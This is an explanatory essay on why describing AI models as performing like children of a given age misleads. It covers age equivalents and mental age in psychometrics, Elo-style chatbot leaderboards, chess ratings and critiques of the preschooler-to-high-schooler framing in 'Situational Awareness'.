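# Why comparing AI benchmark scores to children's ages can mislead

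## What an age score says about a child

An age comparison is a statement that an AI model performs like a child or student of a given age or school level. Developers, researchers and journalists use these comparisons to explain results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. Most readers find an age easier to interpret than a score of 60% on a test they have never seen, because nearly everyone has met a six-year-old. The practice comes from child psychology, where psychologists began converting children's test scores into ages in 1908. Within twenty years, some of them wanted to abandon it.

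In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, an article on the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) reported that human babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models, the systems behind chatbots. To check that, someone would have to estimate how much language a baby hears and how much text a model trains on, then compare what each can do afterwards. This doesn't require a test age, and the claim could be true even of a model that writes better than any child. Saying that a model is at the level of a six-year-old is a different claim, about what the model can do today. For that to be true, a test score has to show something about being six, which is already doubtful, and the same score from a model has to show the same thing.

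### From a score to an age

An age equivalent is the age at which the average child gets a given raw score, which is usually the number of questions answered correctly. To produce a table of age equivalents, a publisher gives one test to a norm sample of many children of each age and averages the raw scores for each age. A tester who later examines a new child looks up the age whose average matches that child's score.

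The finer steps in such a table come mostly from arithmetic. Elena Plante, a co-author of a language and literacy test for six- to eighteen-year-olds, and her colleague Michele Anderson describe the procedure in *TILLS Frequently Asked Question*, a note on why that test has no age equivalents. They explain that a publisher pools all the eight-year-olds, from just turned eight to nearly nine, and then divides the range of scores into monthly steps. A score "at 8 years 4 months" may therefore not be what children of that age get.

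The French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon based age scores on single tasks instead of averages. In 1905 they published a test to identify schoolchildren who could not follow ordinary lessons, and in 1908 they sorted its tasks by age, from three to thirteen. They assigned a task to an age if about three quarters of children that age could do it. A child who could do the ten-year-olds' tasks but not the eleven-year-olds' had a mental age of ten, regardless of actual age. Mental age is the older name for an age equivalent on an intelligence test. Binet and Simon treated a mental age two or more years below a child's actual age as a warning that the child needed help.

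Two years is a long way behind at five and much less at twelve. The German psychologist William Stern therefore replaced the difference with a ratio, the intelligence quotient:

IQ = mental age ÷ chronological age

American psychologists multiplied the quotient, mental age divided by actual age, by 100. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* gives the example of a six-year-old who scores as well as the average eight-year-old and so has an IQ of 133. In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* (1925), Stern complained that American psychologists tended to treat the quotient as a general formula for a person's mental status, when it measured only the capacity to handle set thinking tasks and left out interests, special talents and will.

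The ratio also stops working when people grow up. Suppose average scores on a test stop rising at sixteen. An average forty-year-old then has a mental age of sixteen and an IQ of 40, which in a child would mean severe disability. Testers avoided this by counting sixteen or eighteen as adult. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone thought this fix arbitrary and the whole concept of mental age "a failure". In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), he pointed out that if sixteen-year-olds and forty-year-olds have the same average score, that score is a mental age of sixteen, of forty and of every age between. He also recalled how the journalist Walter Lippmann had mocked the claim, based on army tests, that American adults had an average mental age of twelve or thirteen. Lippmann argued that the army's results were at least as good a norm for adults as a few hundred tests of schoolchildren.

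Thurstone wanted psychologists to stop reporting an age and instead report where a child stands among children of the same age. That could be a percentile, which is the percentage of the group who score lower, or the distance from the group's average in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely scores spread. Modern intelligence tests use the second method. They set the average for every age group at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points, so an average forty-year-old and an average six-year-old both score 100.

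### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A vocabulary test has average raw scores of 40, 50, 55, 57 and 58 at ages six to ten, and at every age the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. A child is "one year behind" if they score exactly the average of children a year younger. The last column of the table shows where such a child stands among children of the same age.

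| Age | Average raw score | Points gained in the year | Percentile of a child one year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | – | – |
| 7 | 50 | 10 | 11th |
| 8 | 55 | 5 | 27th |
| 9 | 57 | 2 | 40th |
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 45th |

A ten-year-old who scores 55 has an age equivalent of 8, because 55 is the average for eight-year-olds. A parent who hears this will probably worry, but 55 is only three points below the average for ten-year-olds. With a standard deviation of 8, that is 0.375 standard deviations below average, which gives a standard score of 94 and puts the child at about the 35th percentile. In a class of thirty, about ten children would score lower. The same thing happens with real tests. *Plan B*, a BCcampus textbook chapter by the psychologist Jennifer Engle, describes a child of exactly eight with an age equivalent of 6 years 10 months on the vocabulary part of a standard intelligence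 test. The age equivalent makes the child look impaired, but the child's score is in the average range.

Thurstone also complained that psychologists were using two definitions of mental age without always noticing, and the same invented numbers show how the two differ. The usual definition gives a score of 55 a mental age of eight because eight-year-olds average 55. The other defines mental age as the average age of everyone who scores 55. The two can give different answers, just as a table of average weights for each height can't be used to look up the average height at each weight. If the tester examined equal numbers of children at each age, then of those who scored 55 about 26% are eight, 25% are nine, 24% are ten, 21% are seven and 4% are six. Their average age is 8.4, and it would rise if the tester added some eleven-year-olds. Anyone who knew only the score and guessed "eight" would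 be wrong about three times in four. This hardly matters with children, since the tester knows how old the child is, but a person who reads an age off a model's score has only the score to go on.

### What happens to a year as the curve flattens

The average child in the table gains ten points between ages six and seven but only one point between nine and ten, so at the older age a single lucky guess can add a year to a child's age equivalent. A seven-year-old who is a year behind is near the bottom tenth of the class, while a ten-year-old who is a year behind scores only one point below average.

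Scores on published tests also flatten with age. On the third edition of the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, going from 50 to 55 raw points raises the age equivalent by four months, from 4 years 0 months to 4 years 4 months. Going from 165 to 170 raises it by nearly two years, from 16 years 4 months to 18 years 2 months. These figures come from *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents*, guidance from Pearson, a test publisher, which advises against using such scores to diagnose children or place them in classes. Averaging age or grade equivalents does not make sense either, because the steps are unequal. Plante and Anderson have seen clinical tests on which one or two raw points change a child's age equivalent by half a year to a year or more. They also say that for pupils in the seventh or eighth grade, the average range of grade equivalents can run from about fifth grade to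 tenth.

Stern argued that the curve flattens because the task has become too easy for older children. His colleague W. Peters held instead that mental development gradually slows. Stern called it meaningless to say that children change less between ten and eleven than between six and seven, because there is no measure of mental growth independent of the tests. A year on the scale is a unit of calendar time, and we don't know how much mental growth it covers.

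In the invented example, the table has no matching age for the half of ten-year-olds who score above 58. Publishers set a maximum age and print a "greater than" sign for scores beyond it. The test provider CEM caps its reading ages at sixteen. In *What are the minimum and maximum age equivalent scores for Reading*, CEM recommends thinking of a child with a reading age of sixteen as having a very good reading score for their age, not as reading like a typical sixteen-year-old.

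Age equivalents remain in use despite these problems partly because standard scores don't show how much a child can do. An average six-year-old and an average ten-year-old both get 100, although the older child can do far more. For this reason, *The Perfect Match!*, a guide to choosing comparison groups for studies of children with developmental conditions, advises against matching on standard scores in most circumstances and recommends raw scores. A child who learns at the same pace as other children also shows no change in standard score. In data on young autistic children, *Sensitivity and Expected Change of Commonly Used Social Communication Measures* found that standard scores changed about half as much over time, on average, as age equivalents did, and it recommends reporting both where possible. People use age comparisons to say how much someone can do and not only how they rank, which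 is a reasonable aim. Raw scores serve that aim with less distortion, but they mean nothing to a person who does not know the test.

### Stages

People who hear that someone is "at the level of a six-year-old" usually picture a six-year-old, not just a number of right answers. A developmental stage would justify that picture, since it is a period in which, according to a theory, a child's abilities share a common organisation and follow a fixed order. An age equivalent doesn't show such organisation or order, because two children can both score 55 with quite different sets of right answers.

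Stern came close to the idea of stages when he wrote that progress in development is qualitative. He thought each age brings new achievements, such as understanding abstract concepts, so the tests for different ages contain different kinds of task and not just harder ones. The best-known stage theory is that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that at around seven children begin to reason about quantities in a new way, and so understand that pouring water into a taller glass does not change the amount. If abilities did change together in stages like this, a tester could identify a child's stage with a few well-chosen questions and predict a good deal about abilities the questions did not cover.

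Researchers disagree about how well children fit Piaget's stages. Many children accept that the amount of clay in a ball stays the same when it is rolled into a sausage, but take another year or two to accept that its weight does too. Piaget knew this and treated it as a lag within a stage. His critics see it as evidence that skills develop more or less separately, at different rates, and depend on practice to different degrees.

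Children with Down syndrome can develop some abilities much more slowly than others. In *The Down Syndrome Profile Emerges Gradually Across Early Development*, D'Souza, Karmiloff‐Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 104 of them on five scales and analysed second tests for 37. At the second test, these 37 were on average about three years and eight months old, with an average age equivalent of 26 months for understanding language and 21 months for speaking. Age equivalents from different scales are not strictly comparable, but the wider analysis also found that speech fell behind comprehension as the children grew. An age equivalent can mislead even on a single scale, because a child with an age equivalent of 24 months for understanding may fail tasks that typical two-year-olds pass and pass others that they fail. D'Souza and colleagues still consider the scores useful for describing groups.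 They also noticed, though only anecdotally, that parents often judge a child's overall level by walking and talking, the abilities easiest to see. Children with Down syndrome are weaker in these abilities, so their parents may underestimate the rest.

### What an age comparison assumes

Giving a model an age assumes that it took the same test as the children. Clinical testing strictly requires this. *Assessment Tools, Techniques, and Data Sources*, guidance from ASHA, the American professional association for speech and language specialists, defines a standardised test as one on which everyone answers the same questions in the same way and is scored consistently. It warns that translating a test invalidates its results. A researcher who types out a question that children heard aloud, or replaces a picture with a description, changes the test at least as much as a translator does. An Elo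 rating, which is calculated from a chatbot's wins and losses against other chatbots, does not involve a children's test at all.

The comparison also needs a relevant norm sample. ASHA tells clinicians not to calculate a standard score if the norm sample does not adequately represent the person being tested, and no sample of schoolchildren represents a language model. Thurstone's remedy cannot be applied either, because a model has no age group to be ranked in. An evaluator can still name a group of children and say where the model's score would fall among them. On the invented test, a score of 55 is at the 97th percentile of six-year-olds, the 50th of eight-year-olds and the 35th of ten-year-olds. A reader who sees all three percentiles together is less likely to imagine a particular child.

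Comparing a model to a child also assumes that abilities go together in the model as they do in children. Headlines rely on this assumption more than any other, but it gets the least attention because it is roughly safe with ordinary children. A child with the vocabulary of a typical six-year-old can very often also run, hold a grudge and remember last summer, although no vocabulary test asks about these things. The assumption fails even for some people. Engle notes that a fourteen-year-old who scores at the twelve-month level on an infant test has lived a very different life from a baby's and is unlikely to function like one. *Binet's Error* (2017) goes further and argues that growth with age and differences between people of the same age have different mechanisms, so a low-scoring ten-year-old is not simply a child who stopped developing at eight. A language model did not grow up as a child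 does, so researchers, including those who give AI systems intelligence tests made for people, have to test its other abilities to find out whether they match those of a child with the same score.

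## Why a chatbot's Elo rating cannot be read as an age

Many of the numbers people quote about chatbots come from votes. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The site turns their votes into a rating for each model, such as 1503. This rating doesn't correspond to any age, because it only measures how the model compares with the others. New models usually get higher ratings than old ones, so a chart of ratings by year looks a little like a child's growth chart.

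### From votes to ratings

An Arena visitor types any question or request, and two models, labelled Model A and Model B, answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to mark answers by the same standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

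Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents. Chess has the same problem, and the physicist Arpad Elo solved it around 1960 with ratings that take the opponent into account. An Elo rating is a number computed from wins and losses that predicts how often one competitor beats another in the same pool. If A has the rating R_A and B has the rating R_B, the expected score of A is:

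E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected score is the share of games A wins, with a draw counting as half a win. Equally rated competitors each have an expected score of 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which means ten wins for every loss.

| A's lead in points | Expected wins for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
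| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Adding rating points multiplies the odds of winning. A lead of 191 points gives odds of three to one, or a 75% chance of winning. If A leads B by 191 points and B leads C by 191, then A leads C by 382, which gives odds of nine to one, or 90%. We can make this prediction even if A and C have never met, but only by assuming that one number is enough to describe each competitor.

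In chess, a player who does better than expected gains K × (S − E) points, where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 20, a player rated 1500 who beats a player rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.36 and gains about 13 points. Arena started with Elo ratings and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve but fits all the ratings to all the votes at once. Chess players improve and decline, so their recent games should count for more, but a fixed version of a chatbot doesn't change, so an old vote is as useful as a new one if the voters and their questions don't change either.

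### No zero and no human level

Adding 500 to every rating changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings:

(R_B + 500) − (R_A + 500) = R_B − R_A

Two models with ratings of 1503 and 1481 could just as well have 2003 and 1981, or 3 and −19. The 400 in the formula is also a convention, since doubling every rating and replacing 400 with 800 would give the same predictions. Chiang and colleagues fix the free constant by setting one model's coefficient to zero. Anyone who runs a leaderboard has to choose such an anchor and can change it later.

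The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has done so more than once. In its test GDPval-AA, models carry out 220 tasks from 44 occupations and produce files such as reports and spreadsheets. AI judges then compare two models' work on the same task. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890, which was 121 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a second version of the test with a new anchor. The July ratings in the table are Artificial Analysis's results as reprinted in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The last column applies the formula to the gap.

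| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gap | Expected wins for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, first version | 1890 | 1769 | 121 | 67% |
| June, second version | 1638 | 1531 | 107 | 65% |
| July, second version | 1593 | 1491 | 102 | 64% |

Opus 4.8 lost 252 points between May and June and GPT-5.5 lost 238, although neither model had become worse. The gap between them changed little, even though Artificial Analysis had also brought in new judges and let the models work for longer. Someone who had matched Opus 4.8's May rating of 1890 to an age would have had to make the model several years younger in June. The anchor has since changed again. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1866, which is lower than Opus 4.8's rating in May.

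The second version did have a human level, because Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000. A leaderboard can have such a level only if its pool includes people's work. On the Kimi K3 card, Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, has 1747 points on this test. If the usual formula applies, it would win about 99% of comparisons with the human work. Those comparisons cover certain office tasks, reflect the preferences of AI judges, and involve the work of adults in their jobs. In version 2.1 the anchor is a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

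Other scales for AI models also have arbitrary anchors. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. According to Globaia, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, even though the numbers look like IQ scores.

### What a gap is worth

The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often one model will win votes against the other, and the difference is often smaller than a ranking suggests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena in March 2026: Anthropic (1503), xAI (1495), Google (1494) and OpenAI (1481). Anthropic's 22-point lead over fourth-place OpenAI meant it could expect to win about 53% of the votes between them. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic and could still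 expect to win 39% of the votes against it.

The Kimi K3 card has larger gaps. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 256 points on GDPval-AA and by 425 on AA-Briefcase, a test made of office projects that would take several weeks. On the 400-point scale, these leads correspond to expected win rates of about 81% and 92%. There is good evidence that Artificial Analysis used this scale for at least the first version of GDPval-AA, because the win rates it gave match the formula. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) equated a lead of nearly 150 points with a win rate of about 70%, and it later equated Opus 4.8's lead of 121 points with about 67%. The 81% is therefore probably about right, provided the second version kept the scale.

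Even if the scale is the same, 92% is not the share of direct comparisons that Fable 5 would win, because the AA-Briefcase rating is not based only on direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its three components. AI judges compare the quality of two models' analysis and, separately, how professionally they present it. The judges also mark each model's work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and the firm converts these marks into artificial matches between models. The newest versions of both tests also account for the judges' unreliability when fitting the ratings, which shifts the scores but largely keeps their order.

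The same two models are 256 points apart on one test and 425 on another, so a point is not a fixed amount of ability. The size of the gap depends on the tasks, the judges and how often the better answer is clearly better. Among the models that Arena's text leaderboard lists as the best at their price, ratings run from 1506 for one that costs $40 per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies bill text) to 1274 for one that costs seven cents. With a gap of 232 points, the cheaper model is still expected to win about one vote in five against the more expensive one. People bring a lot of easy questions to Arena, and voters can like a much weaker model's answers to these just as well.

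### What the votes measure

An Arena vote records which answer someone preferred. Preference is related to ability, and Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters largely agreed with expert raters. But a voter who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, and may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the operators corrected for two biases in votes from a new kind of battle, which starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

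Companies can also tune their models to the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million battles and 243 models, and found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

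When a company tests several versions of a chatbot and picks the highest-rated, some of the advantage is luck. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each measured rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-rated of the ten will on average look about 15 points better than it is, which is more than the gap between first and third place in the AI Index figures. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to lift a win rate from 50% to 64%. Most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the versions.

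Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's battles, while 83 models with public weights had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They doubt that gains like this reflect general quality. They also found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Retirements make ratings less reliable because an old model and a new one that never appear in the same battle can only be compared through a chain of other models.

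In *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report on the dispute, the site's operators called the account of private testing misleading and said they had designed their policy to stop companies from just reporting their highest test score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the rating of a model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. These new votes remove the part of the advantage that came from luck but not the rest, because a version that a company chose for its appeal to Arena voters will keep appealing to them.

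The voters change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. Among the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again later. Yet during 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that had a winner. Over the whole period, the pool of models improved enough that a typical model from the end would have beaten one from the start about 78% of the time, a lead of roughly 220 points.

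This result supports ranking models by comparison, since the comparisons stayed steady while people's standards rose. Age comparisons are less reliable because calling a model as good as a ten-year-old is an absolute judgement, and the absolute judgements in these data drifted. If someone had asked Arena voters in 2023 and again in 2024 how old an unchanged model seemed, their answers might well have drifted too.

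### Chess engines and human ratings

Chess is a natural place to look for a link between the scales, because machines, adults and children all have Elo ratings in it. Enthusiasts' groups such as CCRL and the Swedish association SSDF compile rating lists for chess programs by having them play thousands of games against each other, on comparable computers and with fixed time limits, and computing ratings from the results. Like Arena's ratings, these have no natural zero.

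SSDF tied its list to human ratings through games between chess computers and Swedish tournament players, mostly in the late 1980s, when a good club player could still beat many of the machines. A computer that scored 50% against players rated 2000 was also rated 2000. Later engines got their ratings by playing the computers already on the list. In 2000 the association took 100 points off every rating because the ratings had come to look too high compared with human ones, but this didn't change the predictions for games between engines.

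The link has weakened since then. Serious matches between top players and engines largely stopped after 2006, when the engine Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The ratings of today's engines therefore depend on a long chain of games between machines, and errors can build up along the chain. Rating gaps between engines also may not carry over to human opponents. An engine that runs slightly faster than an identical copy will beat the copy fairly regularly, but a club player would lose to both. Each rating list also uses its own computers, time limits and set of engines, so the same engine can have different ratings on different lists.

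Human ratings also change. In March 2024 the international chess federation, FIDE, corrected what it saw as deflation by raising every rating below 2000, so a player with 1500 points went up to 1700. The strongest engines now have around 3600 points on some lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. If both numbers were on one scale, Carlsen at his best could expect to score under 2% against such an engine. That figure depends on a calibration between human and engine ratings that nobody has properly checked for years, though everyone agrees that the engine would win.

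### Children in the same pool

Children play in the same chess tournaments as adults and win and lose rating points against them, so a rating of 1500 predicts the same results for a child as for a grandparent. But the rating doesn't reveal the player's age. A player rated 1500 may be a gifted eight-year-old with a coach, a teenager in a school team or a pensioner who has played every week for fifty years. Abhimanyu Mishra became a grandmaster in 2021, at twelve. The title requires a rating of 2500, which most people never get near at any age.

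A chess federation could average its members' ratings at each age and publish a table of chess ages, much as test publishers do with age equivalents. If its eleven-year-olds averaged 1200, a player with 1200 points would have a chess age of eleven. The table would describe only children who enter tournaments, a small and unusual group, and it would depend heavily on how long they had been playing. An adult beginner could have a chess age of seven and still hold a job and drive a car. People don't find this puzzling because they know a chess rating measures one skill. They forget this more easily with a chatbot's rating because a chatbot can talk about almost anything.

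### The same curve in school tests

Psychologists use nearly the same formula for test questions. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960 that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability, θ, and the item difficulty, b:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The Rasch model uses the same curve as Elo in different units, with the question in place of the opponent. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. One unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Like Elo, the Rasch scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Test makers often set the average difficulty to zero.

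Elo ratings could therefore be used to compare models with children, but Arena doesn't collect the data needed to do so. A test question stays the same whoever answers it, so a child and a model can be rated against the same two hundred questions and placed on one scale. LEVANTE-bench, for example, compares models with 1,547 children question by question. On Arena, most visitors bring a new question, and they never compare a model's answer with a child's. The questions often have no correct answer either, so a win means that someone preferred one text to another.

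### What a link to children would take

Someone could link Arena ratings to ages with a method much like SSDF's. They would ask children of each age to answer a few hundred Arena questions, enter the answers in blind battles against models, and fit a separate rating for each age. Those ratings would show where each age group falls on the scale. Moving the anchor would no longer matter, because the children's ratings would move with the models'.

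The first difficulty is that the children would lose too often to be rated precisely. A group that wins 2 of 200 battles against a model is about 800 points below it, and a group that wins 1 of 200 is about 920 points below, so a single vote moves the rating by about 120 points. If the group wins none, no finite rating fits the result. The organisers would need some very weak models as intermediate opponents, and they would have to trust that the rating gaps can be added along the chain. Voters would also recognise most of the children's answers at once, so the battles would not really be blind.

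The questions are a bigger difficulty because adults wrote them, many ask for computer code or professional advice, and a typical six-year-old could not read them. The organisers could choose questions that suit children, but the ratings would then come from a different test and be hard to compare with those on the public leaderboard. If they kept the original questions, the ratings would level off with age, as scores on children's tests do, for much the same reason. A nine-year-old and most adults would both lose to almost any recent model when asked for a working program, so the two groups' ratings could be close together. A model rated just above both groups would seem slightly older than nine and slightly better than an adult.

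Suppose the organisers solved all of this and found a model with exactly the same rating as the nine-year-olds. Voters would then prefer its answers to the children's about half the time. The model could earn that rating by being about as good as the children on every topic, or by winning every question about spelling and losing every question about what to do when a friend is upset.

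## GPT-2 to GPT-4 described as preschooler to high schooler

School levels have no fixed unit, unlike Elo ratings, where a given gap in points always predicts the same odds of winning. Yet *Situational Awareness* (2024), one of the best-known forecasts in AI, relies on them. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a former OpenAI researcher who was raising money for an investment fund at the time. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 with a smart high schooler, and expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would then do the work of an AI researcher.

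### The evidence for each label

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler. It could sometimes write a few plausible sentences. His examples include a story about unicorns in the Andes, which he calls very cherry-picked, and a half-relevant paragraph about the American Civil War, the best of ten attempts. When asked for its ten favourite animals, GPT-2 numbered its list from one to five and then went back to three. Its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

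In this comparison, GPT-3, released in 2020, is the elementary schooler. It wrote simple poems and longer stories, corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic and produced a little code. It could also use a made-up word in a new sentence, and companies paid to use it for writing marketing copy.

GPT-4, from 2023, was the smart high schooler in this comparison. It wrote and debugged fairly complex programs and solved difficult problems from school maths competitions. It also scored better than the vast majority of high schoolers on American exams such as the SAT, which universities use for admissions, and the Advanced Placement tests.

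Only GPT-4's "high schooler" label rests on a comparison with students' results. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, Aschenbrenner asked what would have been impressive from a child of that age, not what such children can do. A paragraph about the Civil War would be astonishing from a four-year-old, but many four-year-olds can count to five more reliably than GPT-2 could.

Even the exam results don't place GPT-4 at the high school level in particular. The economist Bryan Caplan gave his own university midterm to GPT-3.5, which got a D, and a few months later to GPT-4, which got an A and would have been near the top of his college class. On many of the school exams, GPT-3.5 scored well below the median student, and GPT-4, released less than a year later, scored near the top. Measured by exam rank, much of the progress from elementary school to high school took place in that time.

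### Counting orders of magnitude

The forecast itself starts from compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders. Aschenbrenner also counts better training methods. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the operations, he treats that as one more order of magnitude of "effective compute". Because these gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add up:

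log₁₀(growth in effective compute) = log₁₀(growth in raw compute) + log₁₀(gain in efficiency)

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Efficiency of methods | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. To illustrate this, he supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train and says that in 2027 a leading company could train an equally good model in about a minute. The arithmetic is correct, since three months is roughly 130,000 minutes.

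He adds a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include letting it reason step by step, giving it a web browser, or training it on people's feedback so that it follows instructions. He doesn't include these gains in the total, but he thinks they are of similar size and will turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues.

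The argument is that about five orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute took models from preschooler to smart high schooler, and about five more are on the way. On this reasoning, models will make another jump of the same size, which will probably take them from smart high schooler to outperforming PhDs and the best experts. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* breaks this into two expectations, that effective compute will grow by another five orders of magnitude and that capabilities will grow by a comparable amount.

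The figures in the table support only the first expectation. For the second, Aschenbrenner cites scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its training compute grows. He says this trend has held over more than fifteen orders of magnitude of compute, and that OpenAI found a similar trend for coding problems over six orders of magnitude. These trends are good reasons to expect a model with more compute to be better. But they track prediction errors and the share of problems solved, and nobody has worked out where a high schooler or a PhD falls on either scale.

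### How far it is from high school to a PhD

Suppose, on an invented scale, that a model gains one unit of ability for every order of magnitude of effective compute, and that effective compute grows by five orders of magnitude every four years. If GPT-2 is at 0, then GPT-4 is at 5. Assuming that GPT-2 matches a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, the preschooler is also at 0 and the high schooler at 5. These assumptions don't determine where an expert would be on the scale.

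| Expert's place on the scale | Units above GPT-4 | Years after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 10 | 8 |

Each row fits all observations up to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's date follows from the middle row, where the expert is exactly as far above the high schooler as the high schooler is above the preschooler. His chart gives no reason to prefer that row. If anything, the way children's test scores flatten with age suggests unequal steps.

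The later labels also describe more than age. A preschooler is anyone of a certain age, but a smart high schooler is one of the better students in an age group, and people with PhDs are adults whom universities selected and then trained for years in one subject. If a preschooler is four and a high schooler seventeen, the models covered thirteen years of childhood in about four calendar years, which fits his remark that AI was moving at "roughly 3x the pace of child development". Another four years at that pace would produce a thirty-year-old, and most thirty-year-olds don't have a doctorate.

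On two of the benchmarks he cites, scores don't follow the order of the school levels. MATH consists of problems from high school competitions. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like maths scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, scored 90%. GPT-4, the "high schooler", scored 52.9% in early 2023, higher than the PhD student. GPQA is a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists with PhDs answered about 80% of the questions in their own field correctly, while people with PhDs in other sciences barely beat random guessing after half an hour or more with Google. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% at the time, between the two groups.

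### What the critics objected to

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) called the comparison of GPT-4 with a bright high schooler the first "leap of faith" in the argument. Unlike a high schooler, GPT-4 could not learn to drive or be trusted not to make up court cases for a legal brief, but it could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which most high schoolers can't. He argues that putting the growth of people and of models on one axis hides differences that would limit models even at a larger scale. Some of his examples, such as arithmetic with long numbers, are now out of date, so they are weak evidence of permanent limits, but they are still fair evidence about GPT-4, the model that got the label.

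Other critics objected that the chart treats compute, calendar time and growing up as the same thing, which makes AI progress look as natural and inevitable as a child's. But a preschooler becomes a high schooler by learning, and increasingly by deciding what to learn. GPT-2 learned nothing after its training ended, and OpenAI got to GPT-4 by training new models. Every preschooler can learn from experience, but Aschenbrenner's ladder only includes this ability at the top, after the PhD, where he imagines automated researchers that learn as they work.

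One reviewer, who agreed with much of the forecast, thought the high school label was reasonable by some measures but too generous by perhaps five orders of magnitude for long-term planning. Aschenbrenner's own estimates also suggest that the label is too generous for long tasks, since ordinary high schoolers manage projects that last a week. He estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes, and that a week's work would take around a thousand times as many.

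His answer was that GPT-4's raw intelligence was mostly there and that hobbling explained most of its failures. The evaluation group METR raised the same underlying GPT-4 model's score on a set of longer tasks from 5% to nearly 40% through further training and better tools, so a failed test doesn't always mean the ability is missing. But his answer makes the label very hard to refute, because any failed test can be blamed on hobbling. It also means the label describes a better version of GPT-4 that nobody had yet built.

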